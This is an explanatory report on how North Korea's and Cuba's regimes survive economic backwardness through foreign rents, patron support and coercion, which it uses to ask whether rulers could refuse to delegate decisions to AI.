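# How technologically stagnant autocracies such as North Korea and Cuba survive, and whether rulers could refuse to delegate to AI

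## What does it mean for a regime to survive while its country falls behind?

North Korea and Cuba are one-party states whose rulers have held power for decades while neighbouring countries grew far richer. Kim Il Sung became North Korea's first leader in 1948, and his grandson Kim Jong Un runs it now. Fidel Castro's guerrillas overthrew the Cuban government in January 1959, and the Communist Party he later led still governs the island. Both cases are evidence against the common expectation that a government which cannot deliver prosperity will eventually lose power. People also cite them in arguments about artificial intelligence, as evidence that rulers can refuse a powerful technology and stay in power.

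The gap is starkest in Korea, which was a single country until 1945. The Bank of Korea, the South's central bank, estimates that the North's gross national income (everything its residents earn, at home and abroad) was 1.87 million won per person in 2025, or about $1,300, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korean economy grows over 3% for 3rd consecutive year in 2025* (2026). The South's was 52.57 million won, so the average North Korean had 3.6% of the average South Korean's income. The gap was this wide even though the North's economy grew 3.5% that year, its third consecutive year of growth above 3%, and output passed its 2017 level.

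Cuba was relatively rich before it fell behind. In *What Went Wrong*, Devereux (2021) compared consumption per person across countries, including government-provided schooling and health care. For 1955 he puts Cuba at $3,734 (in 2017 dollars), level with Argentina, Ireland and Finland and nearly twice Costa Rica's $1,920. By 2017 Cuba's consumption was similar to that of Bolivia and Guatemala. It ranked 17th in the world in 1955, 46th in 1980 and 90th in 2017, in a sample that had grown to 140 countries. From 1913 to 2018, output per person rose eightfold in the median country of his 69-country long-run sample. It barely doubled in Cuba, and only Syria and North Korea did worse.

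Cuba has fallen behind in income, investment and equipment, but not in life expectancy or schooling. Life expectancy in 2017 was about 79 years and the average adult had nearly 12 years of schooling, far above countries with similar consumption such as Pakistan. Devereux thinks doctors under pressure to cut infant mortality have probably misclassified some deaths, but he does not think this explains the whole lead.

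### How much weight the numbers can bear

Estimates of North Korea's GDP are less precise than their decimal places suggest. Jones notes in *What to Make of North Korea's Fastest Economic Growth Since 2016* that the country has not published regular national accounts since the 1960s. Everyone therefore relies on the Bank of Korea, which has made its own estimates since 1991. The Bank describes its method in *Gross Domestic Product Estimates for North Korea in 2022* (2023). Other institutions, including intelligence agencies, supply figures for the quantities that North Korea produces. The Bank multiplies these by South Korean prices, then applies South Korean value-added ratios (the share of a product's price left after paying for materials and other inputs). In effect, it treats a tonne of North Korean steel as if a South Korean mill had made it, with the same waste and energy use. The Bank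 warns against comparing the results directly with other countries' figures. BNN Bloomberg (2019) described the underlying information as a mixture of hard data, suppositions and guesswork.

Most critics think the Bank of Korea overstates North Korea's output. 38 North's *Why and How Estimates of North Korean GDP* (2024) focuses on unpaid labour. When the state sends schoolchildren to transplant rice, the Bank counts the harvest at full value, though the children's families earn nothing. The article calls this a "hidden tax". Byung-Yeon Kim, an economist at Seoul National University, uses defectors' testimony to estimate that the economy shrank by 25% between 2017 and 2022, compared with 8.4% in the Bank's series. NK News' *The flaws in the Bank of Korea's estimates* adds that satellite images and leaked North Korean data also suggest a less productive economy. Defectors are not a random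 sample of North Koreans, so the 25% deserves some caution too. But if the critics are right, the true gap with the South is wider than twenty-eight to one, which makes the regime's survival more puzzling.

The Cuban data have different gaps. The International Comparison Program, which collects prices worldwide to compare living standards, gathered Cuban data for its 2005 round but published no estimate for Cuba because of problems with the national accounts. For 2017, Devereux had to assume that the ratio of Cuban to American consumption was the same as the ratio of Cuban to American income in United Nations figures. He suspects that his errors make Cubans look somewhat poorer than they are. The Maddison Project, the standard database for long-run comparisons, derived Cuba's income level solely from its 1980 income relative to that of six other Latin American countries, according to a passage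 quoted in Nintil's *The paradox of Cuban GDP*.

Even Cuba's population is uncertain. Digi24's *Oamenii și-au pierdut speranța*, relaying a January 2026 report in The Guardian, cites independent demographers who think it has dropped below 8 million, a fall of a quarter in four years. Dividing the same output by a quarter fewer people raises income per person by a third, even if no one lives better. These problems with the data make any claim about Cuba's growth in a single year close to worthless, but they are not large enough to undo its slide of 73 places in a world ranking.

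### Falling behind, and surviving

"Falling behind" can mean relative decline, in which a country's economy grows more slowly than others, or absolute decline, in which its output shrinks. North Korea has done both. The Bank of Korea estimates that from 2012 to 2016 the North's economy grew by about 6% in total while the South's grew by about 15%. From 2017 to 2022, the North's output fell in every year but one. According to Jones, the South's income per person was 22 times the North's in 2016 and about 29 times in 2024, even though the North was by then growing faster than the South.

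Cuba has mostly fallen behind other countries rather than grown poorer. Devereux (2020), in *The Absolution of History*, finds that its output per person rose by 40% between 1957 and 2017, or a little under 0.6% a year. That is slow enough for nearly every other country to overtake it.

The difference between absolute and relative decline matters to a ruler because a regime might withstand one and not the other. Absolute decline shrinks the economy from which the government draws its revenue. Relative decline alone doesn't, but it makes life abroad look better to the ruler's own officials and lets rival countries buy better weapons.

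"Survive" can refer to a leader, a regime or a state. A leader survives by staying in office. A regime is the group that rules, together with the rules by which it picks leaders, and it can outlast any one of them. A state is a territory and population under one set of institutions, recognised by other countries. The North Korean regime has outlived two Kims, who died in office and were each succeeded by a son. The Cuban regime outlived Fidel Castro, who died in 2016. His eventual successor, Miguel Díaz-Canel, is not a relative, and the state media outlet Cubadebate still called him party first secretary and president in December 2026 (*Díaz-Canel asiste a puesta en marcha de sistema de almacenamiento eléctrico*, 2026). A regime can also fall while the state continues, as Fulgencio Batista's did in Cuba in 1959. In East Germany, the regime collapsed in 1989 and the state disappeared within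 a year.

When people say that North Korea or Cuba "survived", they usually mean that the regime did, and this report uses the word that way from here on. Cuba's regime has lasted almost 68 years, but whether it will last another two is an open question. *Cuba, una isla apagada entre dos élites que negocian al filo* (Garbey, 2026) describes an island with constant power cuts and a government trying to placate Donald Trump.

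### The inference about AI

AI adoption means using AI systems as tools while people keep making the decisions. AI delegation means letting AI systems make or carry out decisions that officials, officers or managers used to make. A ministry that rations diesel has adopted AI if a model forecasts next month's shortages and an official then decides which provinces get less fuel. It has delegated to AI if the model sets the rations and dispatches the tankers. The line blurs in practice, because an official who signs four hundred of the model's recommendations a day without reading them has effectively delegated those decisions while formally still making them.

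One could infer from North Korea and Cuba that a ruler can keep decisions in human hands for as long as he likes. Rulers in both countries have kept power through decades of backwardness, which is also the main penalty a government would face for keeping decisions away from AI.

If that were right, it would count against gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture. At least, it would count against the parts of the hypothesis that rely on competition to push governments to adopt AI. But the inference assumes that these regimes really did refuse technology, when they may have wanted it and been unable to afford it. It also assumes that other states will press no harder on a country without AI than they have on these two, and that a productivity gap created by AI would be much like past gaps.

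### The survival budget

Any test of the inference needs an account of how such regimes stay in power at all, and the money is a good place to begin. A ruler does not need a rich country. He needs enough income under his own control to pay the people who could remove him and to hold down everyone else. Those people are the ruling coalition: the officers, officials and relatives whose support keeps him in power. As a condition:

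R ≥ W × p + C

R is the income the ruler controls in a year, W is the number of people in the ruling coalition, p is the average payment to each of them, and C is the cost of coercion, which covers police, informers, prisons and the wages of ordinary guards. Payments can be cash or benefits such as a flat in the capital, an import licence or a place at a good university for a daughter. We call this condition the survival budget, and a regime that meets it solvent.

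Every figure in this example except national income is invented. Suppose that North Korea's ruling coalition has 200,000 members and that each receives $5,000 a year, nearly four times the average income, for a total of $1 billion. If coercion costs another $1 billion, the ruler needs $2 billion a year. That is about 6% of the country's national income, which the Bank of Korea puts at $33.8 billion in 2025.

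The condition does not include national income, so a poor country can have a solvent regime. If the economy shrinks by half while the ruler's own income holds steady, the cost of his coalition and police rises to 12% of national income, but he can still pay it. In a country ten times richer, where private firms and households earn nearly everything and the ruler can collect only $1.5 billion, the same coalition and police would leave him half a billion dollars short.

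The 6% figure makes the bill look easier to pay than it is. The Bank of Korea values northern output at southern prices, but part of the bill is due in foreign currency, which the regime needs for things like a general's imported car. North Korea earns little foreign currency from ordinary trade. Its recorded exports in 2025 came to $470 million, according to CNA. If half of the hypothetical bill were due in dollars, those exports would cover less than half of that amount, even if the ruler took all the revenue. The regime would need other sources for the rest. In the same report, an official at the Bank of Korea linked part of the rise in the North's national income to foreign currency earned by sending troops to Russia. Political scientists call such income rent, meaning income that reaches the rulers without a productive, taxed population.

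Unpaid labour, which complicates the statistics, makes households poorer but leaves the state with the rice that workers grow. The measures that keep a regime solvent can therefore make its country more miserable.

The economist Mancur Olson argued that a "stationary bandit", a ruler who expects to hold the same territory for years, has reason to invest in its growth because he will take a share of what it produces. Devereux finds that Cuba does not fit this idea. Castro's government looked permanent by the mid-1960s, yet output per person rose by only about 25% from 1960 to 1990, while it doubled in communist Eastern Europe, whose rulers also looked secure. Devereux treats this as the central puzzle of the revolution and does not claim to have solved it. The survival budget suggests one possible answer. Growth helps the ruler only so far as it raises R, and it can also raise the other side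 of the budget, for instance by creating people with money of their own, whose loyalty costs more. But bad policy alone would leave much the same record, and Devereux describes plenty of it.

The condition oversimplifies even the ruler's finances. A ruler with savings can spend more than he takes in for several years, and 38 North describes Kim Jong Un doing so after the sanctions of 2017 and the border closure of 2020, when he drew down his foreign currency reserves. More seriously, the condition leaves out belief. Some officials serve for less than they would otherwise demand because they think the cause is just or have never heard a serious case against it.

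It also leaves out most of the effect of fear. C measures what the ruler spends on frightening people, not how frightened they are. An officer who expects prison if the regime falls may stay loyal long after his payments stop. Fear can also work against the ruler, because each officer's choice depends on what he expects the others to do. A coalition that has received every payment on time can still collapse in a week once its members start to suspect one another of leaving.

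The condition also has no term for foreign attack. Giving generals flats and cars does not deter an invader. The amount a ruler must spend on deterrence depends on what his neighbours can afford and build, so relative decline can still lead to his overthrow from outside, even though he could otherwise ignore it under the survival budget.

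## Where do these regimes get the money to survive?

North Korea's recorded exports bring in much less foreign currency than the ruler in the example above needed, but Kim Jong Un's actual income from abroad is many times larger. Bloomberg Economics estimates that his government took in as much as $22 billion between 2022 and 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How North Korea amassed $22 billion despite sanctions* (2026). That is up to $5.5 billion a year, nearly four times the rate of the previous four years.

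The rent such regimes receive comes partly from patrons, foreign governments that supply money, fuel, food or arms on better than market terms for political reasons. The rest comes from theft and from things the state sells, such as artillery shells or doctors' labour.

Apart from its size, rent suits a ruler because it is easier to collect than taxes. To tax farmers, a government has to find their grain, and the farmers can hide it, grow less or ask for something in return. Cheap oil arrives by tanker at a port the government already controls.

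### Soviet sugar prices

The Soviet Union supported Cuba mostly through favorable trade prices. The CIA's *Soviet Aid to Cuba* (1983) estimates that in 1982 Moscow bought 3.2 million tons of Cuban sugar at about 42 cents a pound, nearly five times the world price. It also estimates that Moscow sold Cuba some 80 million barrels of oil that year at $16 each, half the benchmark price of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel.

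Moscow paid about $3 billion for sugar that would have fetched about $0.6 billion elsewhere, a subsidy of $2.4 billion. The discount on oil was worth another $1.3 billion. Together they come to $3.7 billion, close to the CIA's figure of $3.8 billion for all trade subsidies that year. Other economic aid and weapons brought the total to $5.3 billion.

*Assessing the conundrums of the Cuban economy under the revolution (1959–2019)* (Mesa-Lago, 2020) puts Soviet economic aid to Cuba from 1960 to 1990 at $65.1 billion. About 60% of it was price subsidies. At their peak, Moscow paid twelve times the world price for Cuban sugar. The rest was loans, of which Cuba repaid only 0.7%, so nearly all the aid was in effect a gift. Mesa-Lago separately lists another $13.4 billion in military aid.

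Cuba, which had very little oil of its own, also resold part of the oil for hard currency, meaning dollars and other money that sellers anywhere will accept. CiberCuba's *How Cuba Turned Soviet and Venezuelan Oil into Its Largest Source* (2026) cites a 1992 estimate by the *Oil & Gas Journal*, a trade magazine, that the end of these re-exports cost Cuba $1.6 billion, more than its hard-currency income from all other sources.

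Economists disagree about how large the aid was relative to Cuba's economy. Ritter (2021), an economist who writes a long-running blog on Cuba, puts it at 23–36% of national income from 1980 to 1987. Sovilla (2023), in *Soviet Subsidy and Voluntarism*, estimates that it averaged 9% of GDP from 1968 to 1975 and about three times that from 1976 to 1988.

The Soviet subsidy to Cuba is hard to measure because the two countries traded mainly in rubles that Cuba could not spend anywhere else. Most researchers converted these into dollars at the official exchange rate, which overvalued the ruble. Sovilla instead estimated what Cuba would have paid for the same goods on the open market. He priced Soviet wheat, for instance, at what Cuba was paying Canada. For goods with no obvious world price, he kept the official rate but took off 20% for poor quality. This method gives an average subsidy of $3.6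 billion a year between 1976 and 1988.

When Sovilla repeated the calculation using the preferential price that the United States paid its chosen foreign sugar suppliers, the estimated subsidy fell to $2.9 billion. This figure better measures what Cuba gained by changing sides, because Cuba had been the largest of those suppliers before the revolution and gave up the preferential American price for a higher one.

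Much of the Soviet money reached ordinary Cubans, but it went through the state. Sovilla argues that it paid for universal health care, schooling and cheap consumer goods, and that the free services are an important reason part of the population still supports the government. The government set cane cutters' wages regardless of what Moscow paid for the cane, and it could spend the difference on clinics, the army or industrial plans that failed.

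Moscow's motive was strategic. It valued having an ally 90 miles from Florida more than it valued the sugar.

### Venezuelan oil for Cuban doctors

Cuba's next patron was Hugo Chávez, who became president of Venezuela in 1999 and began sending Cuba cheap oil. In return, Cuba sent doctors, nurses, teachers and security staff. Venezuela subsidized Cuba mainly by overpaying for the doctors. According to Mesa-Lago, it paid the Cuban state about seven times as much for each doctor as it paid an average Venezuelan doctor.

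If a Venezuelan salary is the fair price, six-sevenths of each payment was a gift. That probably overstates the gift, since a doctor willing to work in a slum that local doctors avoid may be worth more than the average. Every estimate of Venezuelan aid depends on what price is considered fair. Mesa-Lago puts the whole economic relationship, including ordinary trade and investment, at $16 billion in 2012, or 22% of Cuba's GDP. Ernesto Hernández-Catá, a former International Monetary Fund official whose work Ritter republishes, counts only Venezuela's payments and finds that they peaked at almost 19% of GDP in 2009 and fell to 11% in 2011.

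Chávez was paying for help to stay in power. According to The Insider's *Trump's man in Havana*, Cuban doctors gave free care to millions of poor Venezuelans, which increased support for his government. The article also mentions rumours that Venezuela paid Cuba more than $1 billion a year for security and intelligence services. Cubans did guard Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro, and 32 of them died when American forces seized him in January 2026. Foreign bodyguards are valuable to a president who fears a coup because they have no faction of their own in the local army.

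Cuba seems to have resold Venezuelan oil, as it had resold Soviet oil. American officials claimed that Venezuela was sending about 70,000 barrels a day in 2025 and that Cuba shipped about 40,000 of them on to Asia, while Cubans had daily power cuts. But these officials were arguing for a blockade, and another estimate puts total deliveries at only 30,000 barrels a day, less than the supposed resales. If Cuba resold even half as much as the officials claimed, its government was choosing foreign currency over electricity for its own population.

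The missions grew into Cuba's largest export. Mesa-Lago calculates that professional services, most of them medical, earned $8.9 billion in 2018, or 61% of all exports of goods and services. Cuba's statistics office gave a figure of $6.7 billion for much the same work. Venezuela bought about three-quarters of these services. Host governments pay the Cuban state, which pays the doctors and can keep the difference.

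### How North Korea gets aid from friends and enemies

The Soviet Union and China supported North Korea during the Cold War. The Soviet Union sold it cheap oil and bought goods that nobody else wanted, while China sent food, fuel and military supplies. China had fought for the North in the Korean War, and having a friendly state on its border keeps American troops in South Korea at a distance.

North Korea has also drawn aid from its adversaries, which Cuba has rarely managed. *Pyongyang's Survival Strategy*, a 2010 article by Byman and Lind in *International Security*, lists the "manipulation of foreign governments" among the tools that keep the Kim family in power. It counts more than $6 billion in aid from South Korea, the United States, Japan and China since the late 1990s. North Korea's GDP was then about $20 billion, so the aid was worth perhaps 2% or 3% of output a year.

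North Korea received much of the money in return for small concessions. Kim Dae-jung, South Korea's president, paid for his 2000 summit with Kim Jong Il, the present ruler's father. The United States paid a fee to inspect a suspected nuclear site. In 2008 it announced 500,000 tons of food aid at the same time as a nuclear agreement, but claimed the two were unrelated. South Korean companies also earned the regime foreign currency by running an industrial park and a mountain resort in the North.

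Adversaries pay North Korea both because it has nuclear weapons and because they fear what would happen if the regime fell. Refugees could cross into China and South Korea, nobody might control the warheads, and Chinese and American troops could meet in the confusion. All of these dangers increase as the country gets poorer and better armed, so its backwardness is part of its bargaining position.

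Donors have sometimes made the opposite mistake of counting on a collapse. Byman and Lind repeat a report that some American officials backed the 1994 promise to give North Korea two nuclear power reactors because they expected the regime to fall before anyone had to deliver them.

Even aid that reaches the right people can finance the rulers. Suppose the government plans to spend $100 million on imported grain, and foreign donors then send the same amount of grain free. Every sack may reach a hungry family, but the government can now spend the $100 million on missile parts or imported cars. Byman and Lind describe North Korea using food aid in this way. The argument assumes that the government would have bought the grain. If it would have let people starve instead, the aid frees very little money.

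The regime gains even then, because it told North Koreans that the foreign food was tribute to Kim Jong Il.

### Shells and soldiers for Russia

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 gave North Korea something much more valuable to sell, because Russia was running short of artillery ammunition and North Korea had large stocks in Soviet calibres. By the end of 2025, North Korea was supplying as much as half of what Russia needed in the two most common calibres, according to Ukrainian intelligence estimates cited by the Los Angeles Times. The two governments signed a mutual defence treaty in June 2024, and North Korean troops were in Russia by that October.

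Several organisations have estimated how much Russia owes or has paid North Korea. The Insider's *Северная Корея заработала $22 млрд с 2022 года* includes Bloomberg's breakdown. *North Korea has earned up to $14.4B from military deals with Russia* (Sokolin, 2026) reports a range published by the Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS), a government-funded think tank in Seoul. The Moscow Times' *North Korea Has Reaped $13Bln From Military Aid to Russia* (2026) gives a figure from South Korean intelligence.

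| Who made the estimate | Period | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Economics | 2022–2025 | All income from Russia | Over $14 billion |
| South Korean intelligence | Three years to early 2026 | Military assistance | $13 billion |
| INSS | August 2023–December 2025 | Value of arms and troops supplied | $7.7–14.4 billion |
| INSS | August 2023–December 2025 | Confirmed deliveries to North Korea | $0.58–1.5 billion |

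The last row shows that little of the payment has been observed, so the first three estimates confirm one another less than they appear to. The INSS range estimates the value of what North Korea sent, and the institute thinks only a small part of what it received in return was cash. The Korea Herald's *N. Korea estimated to have earned up to $14.4b from Russia-Ukraine war* puts the confirmed share at between 4% and 19.6% of the total.

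The gap greatly affects any judgement of the regime's finances. Thirteen billion dollars over three years is $4.3 billion a year, or 17% of North Korea's GDP on the Bank of Korea's estimate for 2024 and 25% on the United Nations' lower one. That would be support on the scale that Moscow once gave Cuba. The confirmed deliveries come to between 1% and 4% of GDP a year, which would be useful but modest.

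Im Soo-ho, who wrote the INSS report, expects the true figure to be well above the confirmed one because his count includes only what satellites and public sources can detect, and satellites miss small cargo such as a box of guidance components. Olena Guseinova, who studied the same trade for the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, found that North Korea had sent nearly $10 billion in supplies and received about a tenth of that value in return. She argued that Pyongyang could tolerate the imbalance because it also gained prestige, military exchanges and a way out of isolation.

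If Guseinova is right, Russia is hardly a patron in the usual sense. A patron pays more than the goods are worth, and Russia has so far paid less, at least in things an outsider can price. The treaty and the military technology may make up the difference. But these help the ruler against foreign attack, and he cannot distribute them to the party officials whose loyalty he needs, so only part of this trade counts toward the survival budget.

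The payments for soldiers are smaller but easier to estimate. The INSS puts them at about $620 million between October 2024 and December 2025, including about $35 million for engineers and military construction workers. Russia paid $2,800 a month for an ordinary soldier, up to $5,000 a month for a commander, and $6,000 to $10,000 for each death. An ordinary soldier's annual rate is about 26 times the average North Korean income, but the money goes to the state, and his family may see little of it. At the current pace, the deployment would bring in $560 million a year, more than North Korea's total recorded exports in 2025.

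Much of the arms income is harder for North Korea to access. International sanctions shut the country out of the banking system, so a lot of the money stays abroad, and Russia settles other debts in goods. Still, some of the income appears to be reaching Pyongyang. The Los Angeles Times describes a building boom there and streets full of privately owned Chinese cars, and the Bank of Korea attributes part of North Korea's manufacturing growth to arms production for Russia.

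### Room 39 and stolen cryptocurrency

The Kim family had its own sources of hard currency long before the war in Ukraine. Byman and Lind describe Room 39, a party department that exports gold, silver, steel, fish and mushrooms. It also reportedly trades in narcotics, counterfeit cigarettes and forged banknotes. Analysts put North Korea's total illicit trade at about 40% of the value of its legal exports. A department like Room 39 keeps foreign currency out of the ordinary budget, and the ruler can reward officials with posts in its trading companies.

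Stolen cryptocurrency has largely replaced the forged banknotes. State hackers break into an exchange, where customers keep digital coins, and move the coins to state-controlled accounts. The hackers then pass the coins through many more accounts and foreign middlemen until someone will exchange them for ordinary money. According to RMF24's *Krwawa forsa dla dyktatora. Kim Dzong Un zarabia miliardy na wojnie Rosji*, the analytics firm TRM Labs attributes more than 70% of the value of cryptocurrency thefts worldwide to groups linked to North Korea, up from about 30% in 2017. In February 2025 hackers took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in a single theft, more than three times North Korea's recorded exports for the year. The FBI blamed North Korea for the theft.

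Bloomberg's total sets a rough ceiling on income from hacking. If more than $14 billion of the $22 billion from 2022 to 2025 came from Russia, less than $8 billion came from everything else, including coal, seafood, labour in China and theft. By that estimate, the hackers brought in less than $2 billion a year on average. The regime can spend only part of what they steal, because middlemen take a cut and investigators sometimes freeze coins.

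This is close to an ideal rent for a ruler because it requires a few thousand trained people but no mines, ports, or cooperation from the rest of the population.

### Cuba's hotels, shops and remittances

Most of Cuba's other foreign income starts out in private hands, as when a tourist pays for a room or a daughter in Miami sends her parents $200. The state gets this money by owning the places where people spend it.

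Tourism earns Cuba less than tourists spend there. Cuba's 4.7 million visitors in 2018 spent $2.9 billion. But the economy minister said in 2019 that every dollar of tourist revenue required more than 60 cents of imports, so Mesa-Lago puts the net income for 2018 at about $1.2 billion. The number of hotel rooms had risen by 78% since 2007, while average occupancy fell from 61% to just under 50%. Several Cuban economists have asked why the government kept building hotels.

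Remittances, the money that emigrants send home, come to about $2 billion a year in cash and roughly the same again in goods, according to The Insider. Families who receive dollars have few places to spend them except state shops. Around 2010, prices in these shops included a 140% sales tax, Ritter notes, so the state took 58 cents of each dollar spent there, before any profit on the goods.

Remittances raise R in the survival budget, but they also loosen the government's hold on the people who receive them. A household with a relative in Florida depends less on its state salary and ration book than its neighbours do.

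The armed forces collect a large part of this revenue. Their holding company, GAESA (Grupo de Administración Empresarial), owns hotels, retail chains and import businesses, and has handled remittances. It publishes no accounts, so estimates of its share of the economy are guesses. During Donald Trump's first term, the United States listed some 200 Cuban businesses, including ones under military or intelligence control, and banned American visitors from their hotels and restaurants. The Week's *Why Cuba is under siege* (2026) says Raúl Castro's grandson is close to the company and has reportedly been offering himself to Washington as a negotiating partner.

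GAESA brings foreign income to the ruling coalition more directly than taxation would. In most countries the government taxes hotel owners' profits, and a finance ministry then pays the army. In Cuba the army owns the hotels, so officers don't have to wait for the budget and have a direct interest in keeping the arrangement. This may also answer the economists' question about the building programme, since a company can gain from construction contracts even when the rooms stay empty.

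### Does rent keep dictators in power?

North Korea and Cuba are only two cases, and a regime that lives on rent might have survived without it. Political scientists have tested the link between rent and autocracy mostly with oil, the world's biggest rent and the easiest to measure. Michael Ross started the modern debate in 2001 with *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, which used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He found that countries which depended more on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for income and other differences. He suggested that oil lets rulers keep taxes low and pay for more police, and that oil wealth arrives without the education and skilled jobs that usually come with growth.

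Comparing different countries can mislead, because Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. Wright, Frantz and Geddes (2013), in *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival*, therefore compared each country's years of low oil income with its years of high oil income. They also used better data on how dictatorships end. Earlier researchers had mostly recorded whether a country became democratic, which misses cases like Iran in 1979, where one autocracy replaced another.

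When three political scientists simulated a rise in a country's oil income from the 10th percentile to the 90th, the risk that a new dictatorship would replace the old one fell, but the chance of democracy barely changed. Their summary for general readers, Good Authority's *How oil helps dictatorships survive* (2014), plots these effects without giving the numbers. The full article, *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival*, also finds that dictators with more oil income spend more on their armed forces, probably to pay off officers who might otherwise overthrow them.

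Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed in 2011 that oil causes any of this. They argued that many oil states were autocracies before anyone drilled there, and that within countries over the long run, more oil did not lead to less democracy. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross reexamined the same data and replied that the effect appears only from the late 1970s. Before then, foreign companies kept most of the profit. On this view, oil's effect depends on who controls the income, as the survival budget would predict.

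Lee (2021) finds in *Petro-friends* that leaders are more likely to survive when foreigners own the oil industry, and links foreign ownership to military intervention. A government whose companies pump a ruler's oil has a reason to protect him, so he may lose income but gain that government's protection.

Regime security could also increase oil production, rather than the reverse, because oil companies prefer to invest where they expect the government to last. Comparing a country with itself over time does not remove this problem. Oil also does not protect rulers from every threat. *Curving the Resource Curse* (2020) notes a growing consensus that oil-rich autocrats often face armed rebellion, even though they easily suppress other kinds of opposition.

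Neither North Korea nor Cuba lives on its own oil, so applying these findings to them requires an extra inference. The mechanism fits them well enough, since money arrives from outside and the ruler uses some of it to keep soldiers loyal. But if rent prevents coups, losing it should make them more likely, and both regimes stayed in power after losing most of their Soviet support around 1991. Rent clearly helps these regimes survive, but it can't be the whole explanation.

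### How each source of income can fail

A patron's prices can become unfavorable to its client even while the two remain allies. After world oil prices fell in the mid-1980s, Cuba and other communist developing countries paid more than the market price for Soviet oil, according to a CIA assessment. They kept buying because Moscow accepted goods as payment and sold on credit. Soviet aid to this group fell by a quarter in rubles between 1985 and 1987, and Cuba bore almost all of the cut, a few years before the Soviet Union collapsed.

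Venezuela's oil deliveries to Cuba fell from 105,000 barrels a day in 2012 to 40,000 in early 2019 because Venezuela's economy was collapsing. The United States forced an end to the deliveries in January 2026. Cuba's medical missions also depend on friendly governments. Bolivia, Brazil and Ecuador stopped paying for a total of 9,624 Cuban doctors after their governments changed.

Tourism needs aviation fuel, which Cuba has to import. Long-haul flights stopped in 2026 because planes could not refuel on the island, and tourism was down 58% in the first five months of the year, according to The Week. Remittances are harder to block because travellers can carry cash and goods in a suitcase. They may even grow as more Cubans leave, since many emigrants have parents to support. But emigrants who later bring their relatives out no longer have anyone in Cuba to send money to.

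North Korea's arms sales depend on the war in Ukraine. A ceasefire would cut Russia's need for shells and troops, and North Korea can sell its old stockpiles only once. If Russia has paid for only a fraction of what it received, Kim has no court in which to sue for the rest, and he will have less leverage to collect it once the fighting stops. Cryptocurrency theft depends on careless exchanges. Because most coins move on public ledgers, investigators can follow stolen funds for years and seize whatever reaches a company that cooperates with them.

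Adversaries stop giving a regime aid when they lose patience with it. South Korea shut its industrial park in North Korea in 2016 after the North tested a nuclear weapon and launched a rocket.

China is North Korea's most dependable supporter. Andrei Lankov, a historian of North Korea, compares the Russian money to winning the lottery and Xi Jinping's support to a "pension". But China can reduce that support. It voted for the United Nations sanctions of 2017, and North Korea's annual foreign income fell from $3.2 billion in 2011 to $1.4 billion in 2021, though by then Kim had also closed the border against Covid. China has put economic pressure on North Korea several times without cutting it off, presumably because it would have to deal with the refugees if the country collapsed.

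## What happens when a patron stops paying?

The North Korean and Cuban regimes both survived the loss of Soviet support around 1991, and the Cuban regime was still in power eleven months after Venezuelan oil shipments stopped in January 2026.

### North Korea after 1991

In 1990 the Soviet Union told North Korea that from 1991 it would have to pay hard currency, at world prices, for goods it had been getting on easy terms. North Korea had very little hard currency, so most of the trade stopped. According to *Famine in North Korea* (Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland, 2007), imports from Russia in 1993 were about a tenth of their late-1980s level. China made up part of the loss, but in 1994 it cut its grain exports because prices were rising at home.

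The loss of fuel reduced North Korea's food supply. The country is cold and mountainous, and it had raised its harvests by using a lot of chemical fertiliser and irrigating fields with electric pumps. Without enough fuel, factories made less fertiliser and pumps stood idle. The country couldn't import enough grain to make up the difference, because its factories had little to export. The Bank of Korea estimates that economic output shrank every year from 1990 to 1998, by around 30% in total.

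The state had fed the cities through the Public Distribution System, which took grain from farms at low fixed prices and handed it out in rations set by age and occupation. About three in five North Koreans depended on it. The government launched a "let's eat two meals a day" campaign in 1991 and cut rations in stages. By the mid-1990s, deliveries to many towns, especially in the industrial north-east, had become irregular or stopped. Floods in the summer of 1995 then ruined crops and stored grain, and the government asked other countries for food. Haggard and Noland trace the shortage to years before the floods, although the government blamed the weather.

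Nobody knows how many people died in the famine. Haggard and Noland estimate 600,000 to 1 million, or 3% to 5% of the population. A North Korean official put the toll at 220,000 in 2001, while some aid groups have claimed as many as 3.5 million. The highest figures come from interviewing refugees in China and applying their families' death rates to the whole country, but most of those refugees came from the north-east, where the hunger was worst. *Demographic Changes in North Korea* (Spoorenberg and Schwekendiek, 2012) uses the country's 1993 and 2008 censuses instead and estimates 240,000 to 420,000 deaths. This method avoids the regional bias of the refugee interviews but relies on the government having counted honestly.

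Kim Jong Il took over when his father died in July 1994. He gave the army first claim on food and fuel, under a policy he called "military first". As foreign aid came in, his government also bought less grain abroad. Haggard and Noland think it could have prevented much of the famine by keeping those purchases up.

Everyone else improvised by planting maize on steep hillsides, stripping idle factories for scrap metal to sell in China, and trading food in markets that were mostly illegal. Officials usually allowed this, often for a bribe. In 2002 and 2003 the government moved official prices closer to market prices and gave many of the markets legal status, but it has never been comfortable with the markets. In November 2009 it issued a new currency and let each household exchange only a small amount of the old one, which wiped out many traders' savings.

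Outsiders know of no mass protest during the famine. There were reports of a plot in a north-eastern army corps, which the government disbanded in 1995, but the security forces as a whole stayed loyal. Starving people spent their days looking for food, and many of those strong enough to travel crossed into China. The economy began to grow again in 1999. By then, North Korea was receiving aid from its adversaries as well as from China.

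### Cuba's Special Period

Cuba's imports fell by about three-quarters between 1989 and 1993. Castro's government called the crisis the "Special Period in Time of Peace", a name it adapted from its plans for surviving an American blockade in wartime. Output fell by about a third. The worst year was 1993, when output fell 14.9%, according to a figure the Cuban economist Pedro Monreal cites in 14ymedio's *The Cuban Economy Will Suffer a Much Larger GDP Decline* (2026).

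Farmers replaced tractors with oxen, and the government imported more than a million Chinese bicycles. The average Cuban's food supply fell from around 2,900 calories a day to fewer than 2,000 by official figures, and in 1992 and 1993 some 50,000 people suffered nerve damage that doctors linked to poor diet. Cubans went hungry, but there was no famine. Output fell about as far as in North Korea, so the size of the slump can't explain why only North Korea had a famine. Cuba has a year-round growing season, and its government kept providing rations to the whole population, though in smaller quantities.

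The government also gave up some control of the economy. In 1993 it legalized holding dollars, let people work for themselves in more than a hundred trades, and broke up most of the state farms into cooperatives. It also courted foreign hotel companies, and in 1994 it allowed farmers' markets. It took back some of this control once the economy had recovered. In 2004, for instance, it stopped shops from accepting dollars.

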